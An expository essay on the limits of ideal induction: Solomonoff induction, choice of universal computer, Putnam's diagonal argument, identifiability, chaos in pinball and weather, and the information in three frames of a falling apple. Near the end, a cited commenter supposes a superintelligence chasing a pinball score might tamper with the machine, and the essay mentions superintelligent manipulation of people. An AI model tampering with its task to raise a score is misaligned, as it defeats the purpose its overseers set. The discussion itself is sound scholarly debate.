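The reasoner could instead adopt a hypothesis that treats the camera's speckle as random, which removes the speckle from K, but then it can't avoid mistakes. If just the last binary digit of each colour value is random, every frame contains 921,600 unpredictable bits, and the reasoner guesses about 460,000 of them wrong, no matter how much physics it knows. Only the limit on errors in its probabilities still applies, and random bits do nothing to reduce those errors.

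The other error is to assume that the reasoner learns something from every raw bit, although many are redundant. It may correctly predict millions of bits without learning anything about gravity. K limits the number of mistakes, but the reasoner may have to see vastly more bits than that before it makes them.

A reasoner can learn quickly even when K is large. If a source repeats one complicated picture forever, its K is in the millions, but any sensible predictor will expect the picture again after seeing it once or twice. Chernov and colleagues prove a limit on future errors that replaces K with the complexity of the source given the data so far, plus a small term that depends on the number of observations. Few errors remain once the data contain nearly everything that matters about the source. The data so far don't help in this way if the future depends on something that hasn't yet affected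 the data.

Someone who wants to learn a law of motion also doesn't need to predict every leaf in the background. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study prediction when only some of the bits matter. In their example, a program has to label films as black-and-white or colour. The rule is simple, but a realistic source of films is extremely complex, and the standard limit on total error covers the films and the labels together. They prove that if a k-bit program can compute the labels within a set time, the total squared error on the labels alone grows no faster than k³ times a power of log k, however complex the films are.

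For a rule of 8,000 bits, k³ is 512 billion, not counting the logarithm and an unspecified constant factor. When a more general pattern fixes the bits, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's limit grows exponentially with k, and they don't know whether a better limit exists. These limits are for the worst case, and real learning could be far quicker. But they don't guarantee anything close to "at most 8,000 mistakes" for a simple law that operates inside a complicated picture.

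### What good prediction leaves open

Even where the limit on mistakes is small, the mistakes can come at any time. A source that outputs a million 1s and then only 0s has a short program, because the number one million can be specified briefly. The reasoner will make few mistakes in predicting this source, but it will probably make one at the first 0, after a million 1s. Chernov and colleagues say the method is too general to allow useful statements about how good its predictions are at a particular moment.

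Leike describes the convergence of Solomonoff induction as both fast and slow. The total number of errors is small, but the reasoner's remaining doubt about a perfectly regular sequence shrinks more slowly than any computable function. This is because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A hypothesis that the pattern will break at one of those numbers starts with a fair amount of weight, and no observation counts against it until the sequence reaches that number. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that, as a result, Solomonoff induction considers a zero slightly more likely after 1,000,000 ones in a row than after 982,093, though both probabilities are negligible. Similarly, a reasoner could predict how apples fall for years, almost without error, before making any of its mistakes about relativity.

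The reasoner also doesn't have to settle on one hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter stress that it can predict well without identifying the true source, because the mixture can draw on many hypotheses that currently make the same predictions. If two programs agree on the first trillion bits and differ on the next, those trillion bits leave the prior odds between them unchanged, but this doesn't make the predictions of those bits any less accurate.

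Two predictors can even make exactly the same mistakes while assigning different probabilities. In one of Leike's examples, a source produces a 1 with probability 1/3, and a rival predictor puts the probability at 1/4. If the task is to name the likelier bit, both probabilities lead to guessing 0 every time. Solomonoff's theorem does distinguish the two predictors, because it compares probabilities, and over a long enough run the ideal reasoner would abandon the estimate of 1/4.

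If two programs gave the same probability to every possible observation, no amount of data would change the odds between them. For example, one program might calculate the planets' positions in the sky from orbits around the Sun, and another might get identical positions from circles upon circles around the Earth. An ideal reasoner would favour the first only because it is shorter, and would have done so before seeing any data.

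## How much depends on the assumptions the reasoner starts with?

Whether one program is shorter than another depends on the language they are written in. A built-in command for circles shortens a program that describes planets moving in circles upon circles, while a command for gravity shortens one that describes orbits around the Sun. Solomonoff induction measures program length on a chosen universal computer, and that choice determines the prior, but the theory doesn't specify which computer to use.

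### Changing the universal computer

Suppose that one reasoner uses a universal computer U and another uses V. Since U can run any program, it can run an interpreter, meaning a program that reads code written for V and carries it out. If the interpreter is c bits long, any program for V also works on U with the interpreter in front of it, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, possibly with a different constant. This is the invariance theorem. Each constant depends on the two computers but not on x, so it is the same for a short sentence as for a whole library.

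The theorem also applies to hypotheses, and therefore to the limit on mistakes. If the interpreter takes up 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of code, changing computers raises the limit by at most 1,000 mistakes. Over a billion observations, that is at most one extra mistake per million, which hardly matters. But over 500 observations, the guarantee excludes nothing, because it allows more extra mistakes than there are observations. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) likewise points out that if the shortest program on a computer is longer than m bits, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer than m mistakes in the first m predictions.

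The effect on the odds between two hypotheses can be twice as large. If each computer needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to run the other's programs, the first hypothesis may be 1,000 bits longer on one computer, and the second may be 1,000 bits longer on the other. The two reasoners' prior odds can then differ by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰⁰, and it would take 2,000 bits of evidence to make up that difference.

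Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the effect of switching computers depends on whether we choose them before or after the data. If we choose two computers and then let the data grow, the difference in complexity per bit of data shrinks towards zero, but if we start with the data, we can pick a second computer that makes the difference as large as we like. For example, take a universal computer U and any string of 500 bits, and design a second computer that prints the string if its program starts with 0. If the program starts with 1, the second computer runs the rest as U would. The string may need a program of about 500 bits on U, but it needs only one bit on the second computer, which is still universal because it can run every program for U with one extra bit.

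### Can we insist on a natural computer?

Defenders of Solomonoff induction often reply that natural programming languages differ little, and no ordinary one has a one-character command for printing an arbitrary string of 500 bits. There is some evidence for this reply. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) discusses a method that estimates complexity by running large numbers of tiny programs and counting how often each output appears. According to the paper, the method's estimates generally converge, so they may not depend much on the machine as long as it is "natural".

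That is reassuring about small programs on familiar kinds of machine. But people designed the usual programming languages for similar jobs and borrowed ideas from one language for the next, so the languages' similarity is weak evidence that a reasoner without this history would measure simplicity in the same way. A difference that programmers consider small could also be thousands of bits.

Nobody has found a definition of "natural" that singles out one computer. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined computers simulating one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely. He looked for a set of probabilities over computers that this process would leave unchanged, but none exists. Another idea is to accept only computers that have short interpreters to and from a trusted reference computer, but Leike and Hutter observe that we would then have to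 choose the reference computer.

Short interpreters may not be enough anyway if the reasoner has to act as well as predict. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and picks those with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter give AIXI a "dogmatic prior", which puts most of the probability on a world where any departure from some fixed way of behaving brings zero reward forever. As long as the agent conforms, this world produces the same observations as the usual mixture of hypotheses, so the agent never sees evidence against it. An agent that starts out 99.9% sure that it is in this world stays 99.9% sure, and departs from the prescribed behaviour only if it expects almost no reward from continuing.

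In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. It follows the prescribed behaviour, which gets only every third bit right, and so does worse than someone tossing a coin. Yet the computer behind this prior can run programs written for the ordinary computer if about 10 bits are added to them. If the agent only had to watch and predict, those 10 bits would lead to at most about 10 more mistakes. But because it avoids the actions that would correct its error, the same 10 bits can make it lose most of the available reward forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding good exploration to AIXI eases this problem. Leike and Hutter agree, but warn that the exploration may have serious downsides or be dangerous.

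### No computable method is universal

Even if everyone agreed on which computer to use, nobody could carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam thought such a rule should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no rule can meet both requirements.

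Take any computable predictor and build a sequence as follows.

1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the next bit is a 1.
2. If the answer is more than one half, write a 0. Otherwise write a 1.
3. Show the predictor the bit and go back to the first step.

For any computable predictor, diagonalisation constructs a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. It sets each bit to a value that the predictor gives a probability of no more than one half. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it using only the predictor's code and a few more lines.

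A simple predictor can estimate the probability that the next bit is 1 by adding one to the number of 1s it has seen and dividing by the number of bits so far plus two.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequence 101010… defeats it, though a child would recognise the pattern. A better predictor would predict it correctly, but the same three steps produce another sequence that defeats the better predictor. We can keep adding these sequences to a predictor's list of hypotheses, but a new sequence will defeat each enlarged predictor.

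Solomonoff's mixture learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's proof it can't be computable. Putnam's construction fails at its first step here, because no program can compute the mixture's probabilities. A program can run all other programs side by side and raise its estimate of a string's probability whenever one of them prints the string. But a prediction is one such estimate divided by another, so it can rise or fall as the computation continues, and the program can't compute how close it is to the right answer.

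Sterkenburg considers stopping the computation at some point and using the current estimate. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, no machine could follow the procedure.

Solomonoff's mixture also relies on an assumption about the world, since its guarantees cover only data from a computable source. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that nature, as far as he knew, was not subject to the same computability restrictions as statisticians. Many physicists would happily assume that nature is computable, but the reasoner still assumes it before seeing any data.

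### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the objection that the choice of computer is arbitrary by saying that reasoners with different computers come to agree as the data accumulate. To the objection that the mixture is uncomputable, they reply that we can approximate it. Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations don't always converge.

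Putnam's construction shows how two computable predictors can receive the same data for ever without coming to agree. Let A be a computable approximation, and let S be the sequence that defeats it, built with the three steps. Let B be a predictor that gives a weight of 999/1,000 to A's predictions and 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that S will appear. If S does appear, B makes at most nine mistakes and then becomes almost certain of each new bit, while A never gives the right bit a probability above one half. Two exact Solomonoff mixtures would almost certainly agree in the end if the data came from a computable source, because both give that source some weight.

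It is reasonable to call the sequence contrived and to assume that a webcam is unlikely to produce data designed to defeat a particular algorithm, but this is another assumption about the world, and a universal method was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. The dilemma affects arguments that go from what the ideal reasoner could infer to what a machine would infer. The ideal reasoner itself is unaffected because it doesn't need approximations.

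### Why a reasoner needs preferences

Every choice of prior seems open to objection, but a reasoner with no preferences at all would learn nothing about what it hasn't yet seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with a small example. An unknown rule assigns each number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range. We learn that it assigns 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want to know what it assigns to 0.

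There are 19¹⁶ rules that fit these observations, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly one nineteenth of them assign 0 to 0, another nineteenth assign 1 to 0, and so on for every possible answer. A reasoner that considers all the rules equally likely therefore gives each answer a probability of 1/19, just as it did before it saw anything. Most people would guess 0, because they expect the rule to be f(x) = x. But the rule

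f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also fits if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and it assigns 9 to 0. The data can't tell us which of the two to prefer.

Results of this kind are known as no-free-lunch theorems. They show that every learner needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that lead it to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. A bias that improves learning for some rules must worsen it for others. The theorems about Solomonoff induction are consistent with this, because Solomonoff induction starts with a strong preference for short programs and so does not treat all rules as equally likely.

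Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone could not have taught us to prefer simple rules, because the same counting argument applies to experience. A series of past problems is itself a set of data, and without a bias we can infer nothing from it about the next problem. They make the same point about evolution. A huge population could start with every possible rule equally common, each creature following one rule and dying if it gives a wrong answer. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, the survivors would all agree about those three numbers, but only one in nineteen would survive a test on 0. Natural selection can produce creatures that generalise well only if some rules were already more common than others in the original population. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution had this advantage, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

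### The case for universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues nevertheless give universal induction its strongest defence. They accept that simplicity depends on the language, and that a universal prior can spread its probability in any way over strings of a given length. They ask which predictors a particular reasoner could obtain, rather than which language is the correct one. The answer depends on everything the reasoner already has access to, which they call its information vantage point.

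Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone who starts with nothing needs the whole play to specify it. Someone with the right software can use a compressed file, someone with an internet connection needs only a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. In the formal version, the universal computer can look things up in a store of data, q, which might contain the whole web and every known programming language. A program that uses this material can be short, because it only has to specify where the material is. The original choice of computer then matters much less, because if q contains a more suitable one, the reasoner can use that instead.

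They measure the performance of a predictor by its loss, the total of log₂ (1/p) over all the steps, where p is the probability it gave to what really happened. Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point with any rival predictor on any data:

loss of Solomonoff induction − loss of the rival ≤ information about the data in the rival's code that is not in q

apart from a constant that depends only on the universal computer. A rival that contains next year's sports results will predict them better, but no short program could have created that information. So a rival can do much better only if its code already contains part of the answer. The guarantee is comparative, and Ebtekar and colleagues say plainly that they can't be sure the predictions will be accurate. What they rule out is a realistic alternative that would be substantially better.

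This is a good answer to the charge that the ideal is arbitrary, but it also makes the ideal depend on what the reasoner already knows. Unlimited computing power can make up for some missing knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with enough computing power, even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. They don't think computing power could replace the measurements of modern telescopes.

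Sterkenburg is less convinced that the theory provides useful guidance. He disputes the common claim that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. He argues that the mixture eventually predicts well because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and that other weights would also work. Any predictor can also count as preferring simplicity if we choose a language that gives short descriptions to whatever the predictor considers probable.

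The proof of eventual success supports his view, because it doesn't require simpler hypotheses to have more weight. The weights do affect how quickly the reasoner succeeds. Since they can't add up to more than one, no prior can give more than 1,000 hypotheses a weight above 1/1,000, and a reasoner learns fastest if the truth is among those it favours. This is a reason to favour hypotheses that are likely to be true, but the mathematics doesn't show that these are the ones with short programs.

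Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff induction is a useful ideal for machine learning. He argues that for any computable method, we can find a universal computer and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation to the ideal. Telling researchers to approximate the ideal therefore gives them little direction. Every approximation also loses the guarantee of learning all computable patterns, which was the reason to admire the ideal. He thinks researchers would do better to study the inductive bias that their methods inevitably have.

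Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate universal induction. Zenil and colleagues, who tested 26 language models on sequences of digits, disagree. A mixture of predictors that gives a tenth of its weight to a simple one can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind a predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared, and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Over 256 digits, the best three models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, which would fit a mixture that gave the simple predictor less weight. Others kept falling further behind. These were fairly small models, with at most 35 billion parameters, so the test provides little evidence about the strongest systems.

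The disagreement about the ideal is narrower than it looks, because both sides accept that every learner needs a bias and that simplicity is relative to a language. Ebtekar and colleagues have shown that a reasoner can use everything it already knows without doing much worse than any realistic rival. But their theorem also contains a constant, and Sterkenburg is right that the theorem doesn't determine which prior to start from when data are scarce.

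### When there is little data

Suppose two ideal reasoners compare the same two theories, X and Y. X is 20 bits shorter than Y on the first reasoner's computer and 20 bits longer on the second's. Each observation provides half a bit of evidence for X.

| Observations | Evidence for X | First reasoner's probability of X | Second reasoner's probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
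| 20 | 10 bits | over 99.9999% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 20 bits | over 99.9999% | 50% |
| 60 | 30 bits | over 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Both reasoners apply Bayes' theorem perfectly to the same data. After 20 observations, one is practically certain of X, while the other gives it a probability of about one in a thousand. After 60 observations they agree, and their choice of computer makes almost no difference.

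A difference of 20 bits is small, less than three characters of code. The less evidence the data provide, the more the conclusion depends on the prior, so two flawless reasoners can still hold opposite beliefs after a few observations. We therefore cannot say what an ideal reasoner would infer from a small amount of data without specifying its prior, including any knowledge it starts with.

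## What can no reasoner recover from the data?

An ideal reasoner with an excellent prior may still be unable to tell whether a blurred digit in a photograph of a number plate is a 3 or an 8. If the camera would have recorded the same pixels in both cases, further thought can't help. Such limits depend on how the data came about, so they apply to Solomonoff induction as much as to a person.

### Information lost on the way

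Suppose that light from a scene X produces the readings Y on a camera's sensor, and that software turns those readings into a file Z. If the file depends on the scene only through the readings, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The data processing inequality implies that the file can't contain more information about the scene than the readings did, whatever the software does. It also covers everything a reasoner does with the file afterwards, because that is only more processing.

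Rounding is the clearest example. A brightness between 0 and 255 takes 8 binary digits. If software rounds each value down to a multiple of 16, only 4 digits remain, and a pixel stored as 96 could have been anything from 96 to 111.

Blur alone can remove less information than it seems to. For example, a blur might replace each pixel in a row with the average of that pixel and the next. Anyone who knows the exact averages and the first original pixel can work out the rest of the row one pixel at a time. But if the camera also rounds each average to a whole number, it discards whether the two pixels' sum was odd or even. The resulting errors build up along the row, and after 100 pixels the calculated brightness is typically off by about 5 levels.

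Reversible compression, such as PNG, loses no information. JPEG makes files smaller by discarding fine detail, and no program can recover exactly what that detail was from the file. Software that "enhances" a blurred face fills in features that are common in other faces. The result may be right, but the added information comes from those other faces, not the photograph. Similarly, someone could identify the blurred digit by looking up which of the two number plates belongs to a red car.

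Processing can discard much of the data without losing any information relevant to the question. If we record only the number of heads in a thousand coin tosses, we lose their order but keep all the information they contain about the coin's bias.

To study how missing detail affects AI models, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained 12 neural networks of the same design on records that varied in completeness. The records came from a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The network with the most complete record learned fairly accurately how quickly small errors grow. A network that saw only the slow variables, at longer intervals, learned a rate about eight times too low. Yet the second network forecast the slow variables much better, because it had no fast variables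 to magnify its errors. Discarding data can therefore help a bounded reasoner, but it can't be expected to help an ideal one, which could ignore whatever it didn't need.

### Noise and systematic error

Even when information does reach the data, noise limits how precisely anyone can read it. The Cramér-Rao bound, named after the statisticians Harald Cramér and C. R. Rao, applies to any method of estimation that is right on average. For n independent observations,

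typical error ≥ 1 / √(nF)

F is the Fisher information of a single observation, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible readings change when the true value changes. If the readings scatter around the truth in a bell curve with a typical error of σ, then F is 1/σ² and the bound is σ/√n. The average of the readings achieves this bound, so no other method that is right on average can do better.

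Because of the square root, each extra decimal digit takes a hundred times as many observations, as it did for the coin's bias. The table shows this for a ruler whose readings have a typical random error of 1 mm. In the last column, the ruler also has a fault that adds 0.1 mm to every reading.

| Readings | Error of the average, accurate ruler | Error of the average, faulty ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1.005 mm |
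| 100 | 0.1 mm | 0.14 mm |
| 10,000 | 0.01 mm | 0.1005 mm |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 mm | 0.1 mm |

Averaging does not reduce a systematic error, because the error shifts every reading the same way. Someone using the faulty ruler learns almost nothing from the last 990,000 readings.

A good prior can beat the bound when observations are few. Already knowing the length to within about 0.1 mm provides as much information as 100 readings, which adds little to a million readings. The bound also assumes that the probabilities change smoothly with the true value. Learning can be faster where they change abruptly. For instance, someone who sees a random sample of n serial numbers that run from 1 to an unknown maximum can estimate the maximum with an error that shrinks like 1/n, so another digit of precision takes only ten times as many observations.

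Noise can even be useful. A perfectly steady digital scale that shows whole grams will always display 70 for an object of 70.3 grams. If vibrations shift the measurement by a gram or so, the scale will sometimes show 69, 71 or 72, and the average of many readings will be close to 70.3.

### Hypotheses that predict the same data

The owner of the faulty ruler might consider whether the table is 1,000.1 mm long and the ruler is accurate, or the table is 1,000 mm long and the ruler adds 0.1 mm. Both hypotheses give the same probability to every reading, so the likelihood ratio is always one. A quantity or law is identifiable if enough data of the given kind could distinguish it from every alternative. The table's length isn't identifiable from this ruler alone, but it could be identified with a second, trustworthy ruler.

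Cause and effect often raise the same problem. Suppose a survey asks people whether they take a daily walk and whether they sleep well.

| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Walk daily | 40% | 10% |
| Don't walk daily | 10% | 40% |

Three hypotheses predict exactly the percentages in the table. In the first, half of all people walk daily, and walking raises the chance of good sleep from 20% to 80%. In the second, half of all people sleep well, and good sleep raises the chance of a daily walk from 20% to 80%. In the third, half of all people are in good health, and health causes both habits without either affecting the other. Even a survey of a billion people would leave the prior odds between these hypotheses unchanged.

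If a doctor persuaded everyone to walk, 80% would sleep well if walking causes good sleep, but the figure would stay at 50% if good sleep causes walking. Whether a reasoner can tell the hypotheses apart thus depends on the kind of data, which is one reason to choose experiments that separate them. Stronger assumptions can also help identify the cause. If the effect is a straight-line function of the cause plus independent noise, and the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, only one direction of causation fits the data.

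Without such help, only the prior can favour one hypothesis over another, as with the Sun-centred account of the planets. Someone in a closed cabin has the same problem, because they can't tell gravity from the steady acceleration of a spaceship.

### Rebuilding a system from one variable

Despite these limits, a reasoner can learn about things it doesn't measure directly. A single photograph of a swinging pendulum shows its position but not which way it is moving. Two photographs taken in quick succession show both, although neither records motion on its own.

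In 1981 the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved a remarkable generalisation of this. Take one measured quantity, s, and list its present value together with its values at equal intervals in the past:

(s(t), s(t − τ), s(t − 2τ), …, s(t − (m − 1)τ))

Each list of m numbers is a point in m-dimensional space, and these points trace out a shape over time. Suppose the system's long-run states form a smooth shape with d dimensions. If m is at least 2d + 1, then for almost any choice of s, each point on the traced shape corresponds to exactly one of these states, and nearby points correspond to nearby states.

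The copy may be stretched or bent, but it keeps the number of dimensions, any loops and the rate at which nearby states drift apart. Mathematicians later extended the theorem to the more intricate shapes typical of chaotic systems. One such shape comes from three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 to describe a fluid heated from below. The system's states form a pair of wings, and recording only the speed and direction of the circulation, which is a single variable, is enough to rebuild both.

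"Almost any" has exceptions, however. Another of Lorenz's variables describes how the temperature changes with height, and it behaves the same way whether the fluid circulates clockwise or anticlockwise, so someone who records only that variable can never find out which wing the system is on.

The other conditions are demanding: the system must follow fixed, deterministic rules, the measurements must be exact, and the recording must last long enough to cover the whole shape. Even when all the conditions hold, a reasoner learns only how the hidden variables behave together, not what they are.

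An estimate of how much data a task requires can be far too high if it assumes a poor method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting the weather purely from past records would require about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models now do it well with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that forecasters would wait for a close match to today's weather, while neural networks generalise and can apply what happened in one region to another. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that the lack of fine detail in the training data also helps, as it did in their simplified atmosphere.

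### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Knowing a system's rules perfectly is not enough to predict it far ahead if it is chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm.

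Consider two possible paths of the ball, parallel and a tiny distance b apart.

1. The paths meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different places. Seen from the centre of the disk, these places are at least b/R apart in angle.
2. Since the ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, the directions of the two paths now differ by at least 2b/R.
3. The ball travels at least L before it reaches the next disk, so by then the paths are at least 2Lb/R apart.

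With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it begins at the width of an atom, it grows as follows.

| Bounces | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 3 | 0.0000125 mm |
| 6 | 0.0016 mm |
| 9 | 0.2 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces, the uncertainty is larger than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces, because the uncertainty grows fivefold with each bounce and 5⁴ is 625. With each bounce, the observer loses log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about the ball's position.

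Heninger treats an atom's width as the best possible precision because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how exactly a position and a speed can both be definite. For an object as heavy as a pinball, the quantum limit is much lower. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculate that a billiard ball has a minimum uncertainty of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, two million times smaller than an atom. At that precision, Heninger's pinball would remain predictable for about 21 bounces. Billiard balls in their example travel a metre between collisions, so errors grow about seventyfold each time, and quantum uncertainty makes the balls' paths unpredictable after only 8 collisions. Heninger's figure of 12 bounces is therefore too low as a limit in principle, but the actual limit is not much higher.

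The same growth of errors that makes a chaotic system's future hard to predict can make its past easier to reconstruct. Suppose an observer knows the table exactly and films the ball for 12 bounces with a camera accurate to about a centimetre. Starting points more than an atom's width or so apart would have led to visibly different paths, so the observer can use the film to work out where the ball started almost to the width of an atom.

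### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

In pinball, each fivefold gain in precision makes one more bounce predictable. Weather may be harder to predict, because the smallest disturbances in the atmosphere seem to grow fastest. If one improvement in measurement extended the forecast by four days, the next by two, the next by one, and so on, all the improvements together would never extend it by more than eight days.

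Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested this with a conventional forecasting model based on the equations of physics. They reduced the error in the starting conditions in steps to a thousandth of its present size. Forecasts improved steadily until the error was about a tenth of today's, and then the gains dwindled. By their measure, the limit of forecasting was 12 to 13 days. Tiny errors grew very rapidly in storm clouds within hours and then spread to larger weather systems.

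Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the usual limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts. They used GraphCast, an AI model trained on past weather, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they slightly adjusted the starting conditions to bring the forecast as close as possible to the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. When they fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of later weather, the forecasts kept some skill for about 33 days.

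Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. They claim that such starting conditions exist, which would be surprising if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks. But their method is like filming the pinball and then working out where it started. Forecasts they fitted to 14 days of weather lost their advantage around day 30, only about 16 days after the last observation used.

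Some of the changes to the starting conditions must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults, because they helped a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less. When Vonich and Hakim gave Pangu-Weather the improved starting conditions, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day.

A later experiment by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, made this a clear case of non-identifiability. Correcting the starting conditions reduced the total error over ten days by 79%, correcting GraphCast itself reduced it by 76%, and correcting both reduced it by 80%. Nobody could tell from the fit alone whether the starting conditions or the model had been wrong. Vonich and Hakim made some progress by accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's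 forecast, although two models can share a mistake. Letting the corrections to GraphCast vary from day to day improved the fit further, so they may have been partly fitting accidents of that particular weather. They are now less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit for predicting the atmosphere.

Selz and Craig tested six AI models, including GraphCast, and found that none reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. A model without that growth may make the atmosphere seem more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may matter little to large weather systems, and that it may be correct for the AI models to leave them out.

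The highest estimate is about 129 days, from Zoltan Toth and Wei Zhang, as reported in Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* They reason that sunlight brings quantum randomness into the atmosphere, and that all predictability must be gone once sunlight has replaced all the atmosphere's energy. This is an upper limit and doesn't show that forecasts that long are possible. Estimates therefore range from under two weeks to over four months, and even the highest is too short for predicting storms a year ahead.

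### Controlling what nobody can predict

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude from such examples that there is a low limit on how well even an unlimited intelligence could perform some tasks. Uncertainty in a chaotic system grows exponentially, so each tenfold improvement in measurement extends a forecast by only the same fixed amount of time. They accept that the statistics of a chaotic system can often be predicted, as when climate records give the usual range of temperatures for July, but in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate, though they regard much of this as unsolved.

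Critics mostly accepted the pinball calculation but rejected Heninger's inference that someone who can't predict a system can't plan to perform consistently well. Expert pinball players perform consistently well. Heninger himself describes how they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. One commenter added that a superintelligence that really wanted a high score might use a magnet or tamper with the machine.

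Feedback can also control a chaotic system directly. Suppose a player can see the ball to within 0.1 mm and nudge it after every bounce. The error grows to 0.5 mm by the next disk, but the player corrects it before it can compound over 12 bounces. Commenters cited experimental fusion reactors, in which fast control systems hold a turbulent plasma in place without a long-range forecast of its motion. Similarly, someone trying to win over a stranger doesn't need to predict the whole conversation, since they can listen and adjust.

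Another reply is that the argument from chaos, if it worked, would also rule out much of what people have already done. They have built cities and cured diseases in the same chaotic world that any AI would face. To show that a superintelligence couldn't do much better, one would have to show that people have already found most of the world's predictable patterns, and chaos theory provides no evidence of that.

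As the critics say, limits on prediction don't translate directly into limits on power. But control requires a steady supply of new data. The player loses 2.3 bits of information about the ball's position with each bounce, so they have to gain at least that much per bounce by watching it. A reasoner with only a recording of the first bounce and no way to touch the table can't work out where the ball will be after the thirtieth.

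## Could three frames of a falling apple lead to a theory of gravity?

A webcam is a measuring instrument, so we can calculate how much three frames of a falling apple would reveal about gravity. Suppose the camera films the apple from the side at 30 frames a second, and each pixel covers 1 mm of the scene.

### What the three frames measure

If the apple has fallen to x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the three frames, then

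x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁ = g × (1/30 s)² = g/900 ≈ 1.09 cm

whatever speed it had at the start. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the result is about 11 pixels. If the reasoner places the apple only to the nearest pixel, each position has a typical error of 0.29 pixels. Because x₂ counts twice, the typical error of the whole expression is 0.29 × √6, or 0.71 pixels, which is 6.5% of the result. An apple covers thousands of pixels, so a careful reasoner could use its whole outline and perhaps bring the error below 1%.

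Even so, a reasoner that initially considered every value from 0 to 100 pixels equally likely would gain only about five bits from the cruder measurement. It also couldn't learn g in ordinary units without knowing the frame rate and the size of apples. An apple ten times as wide and ten times as far away, filmed at about a third of the frame rate, would produce the same three pictures.

Three frames provide little test of whether the apple's acceleration is constant, because a parabola can pass through any three heights. Motion blur would help a little by showing the apple's speed within each frame, but without it the test requires a fourth frame.

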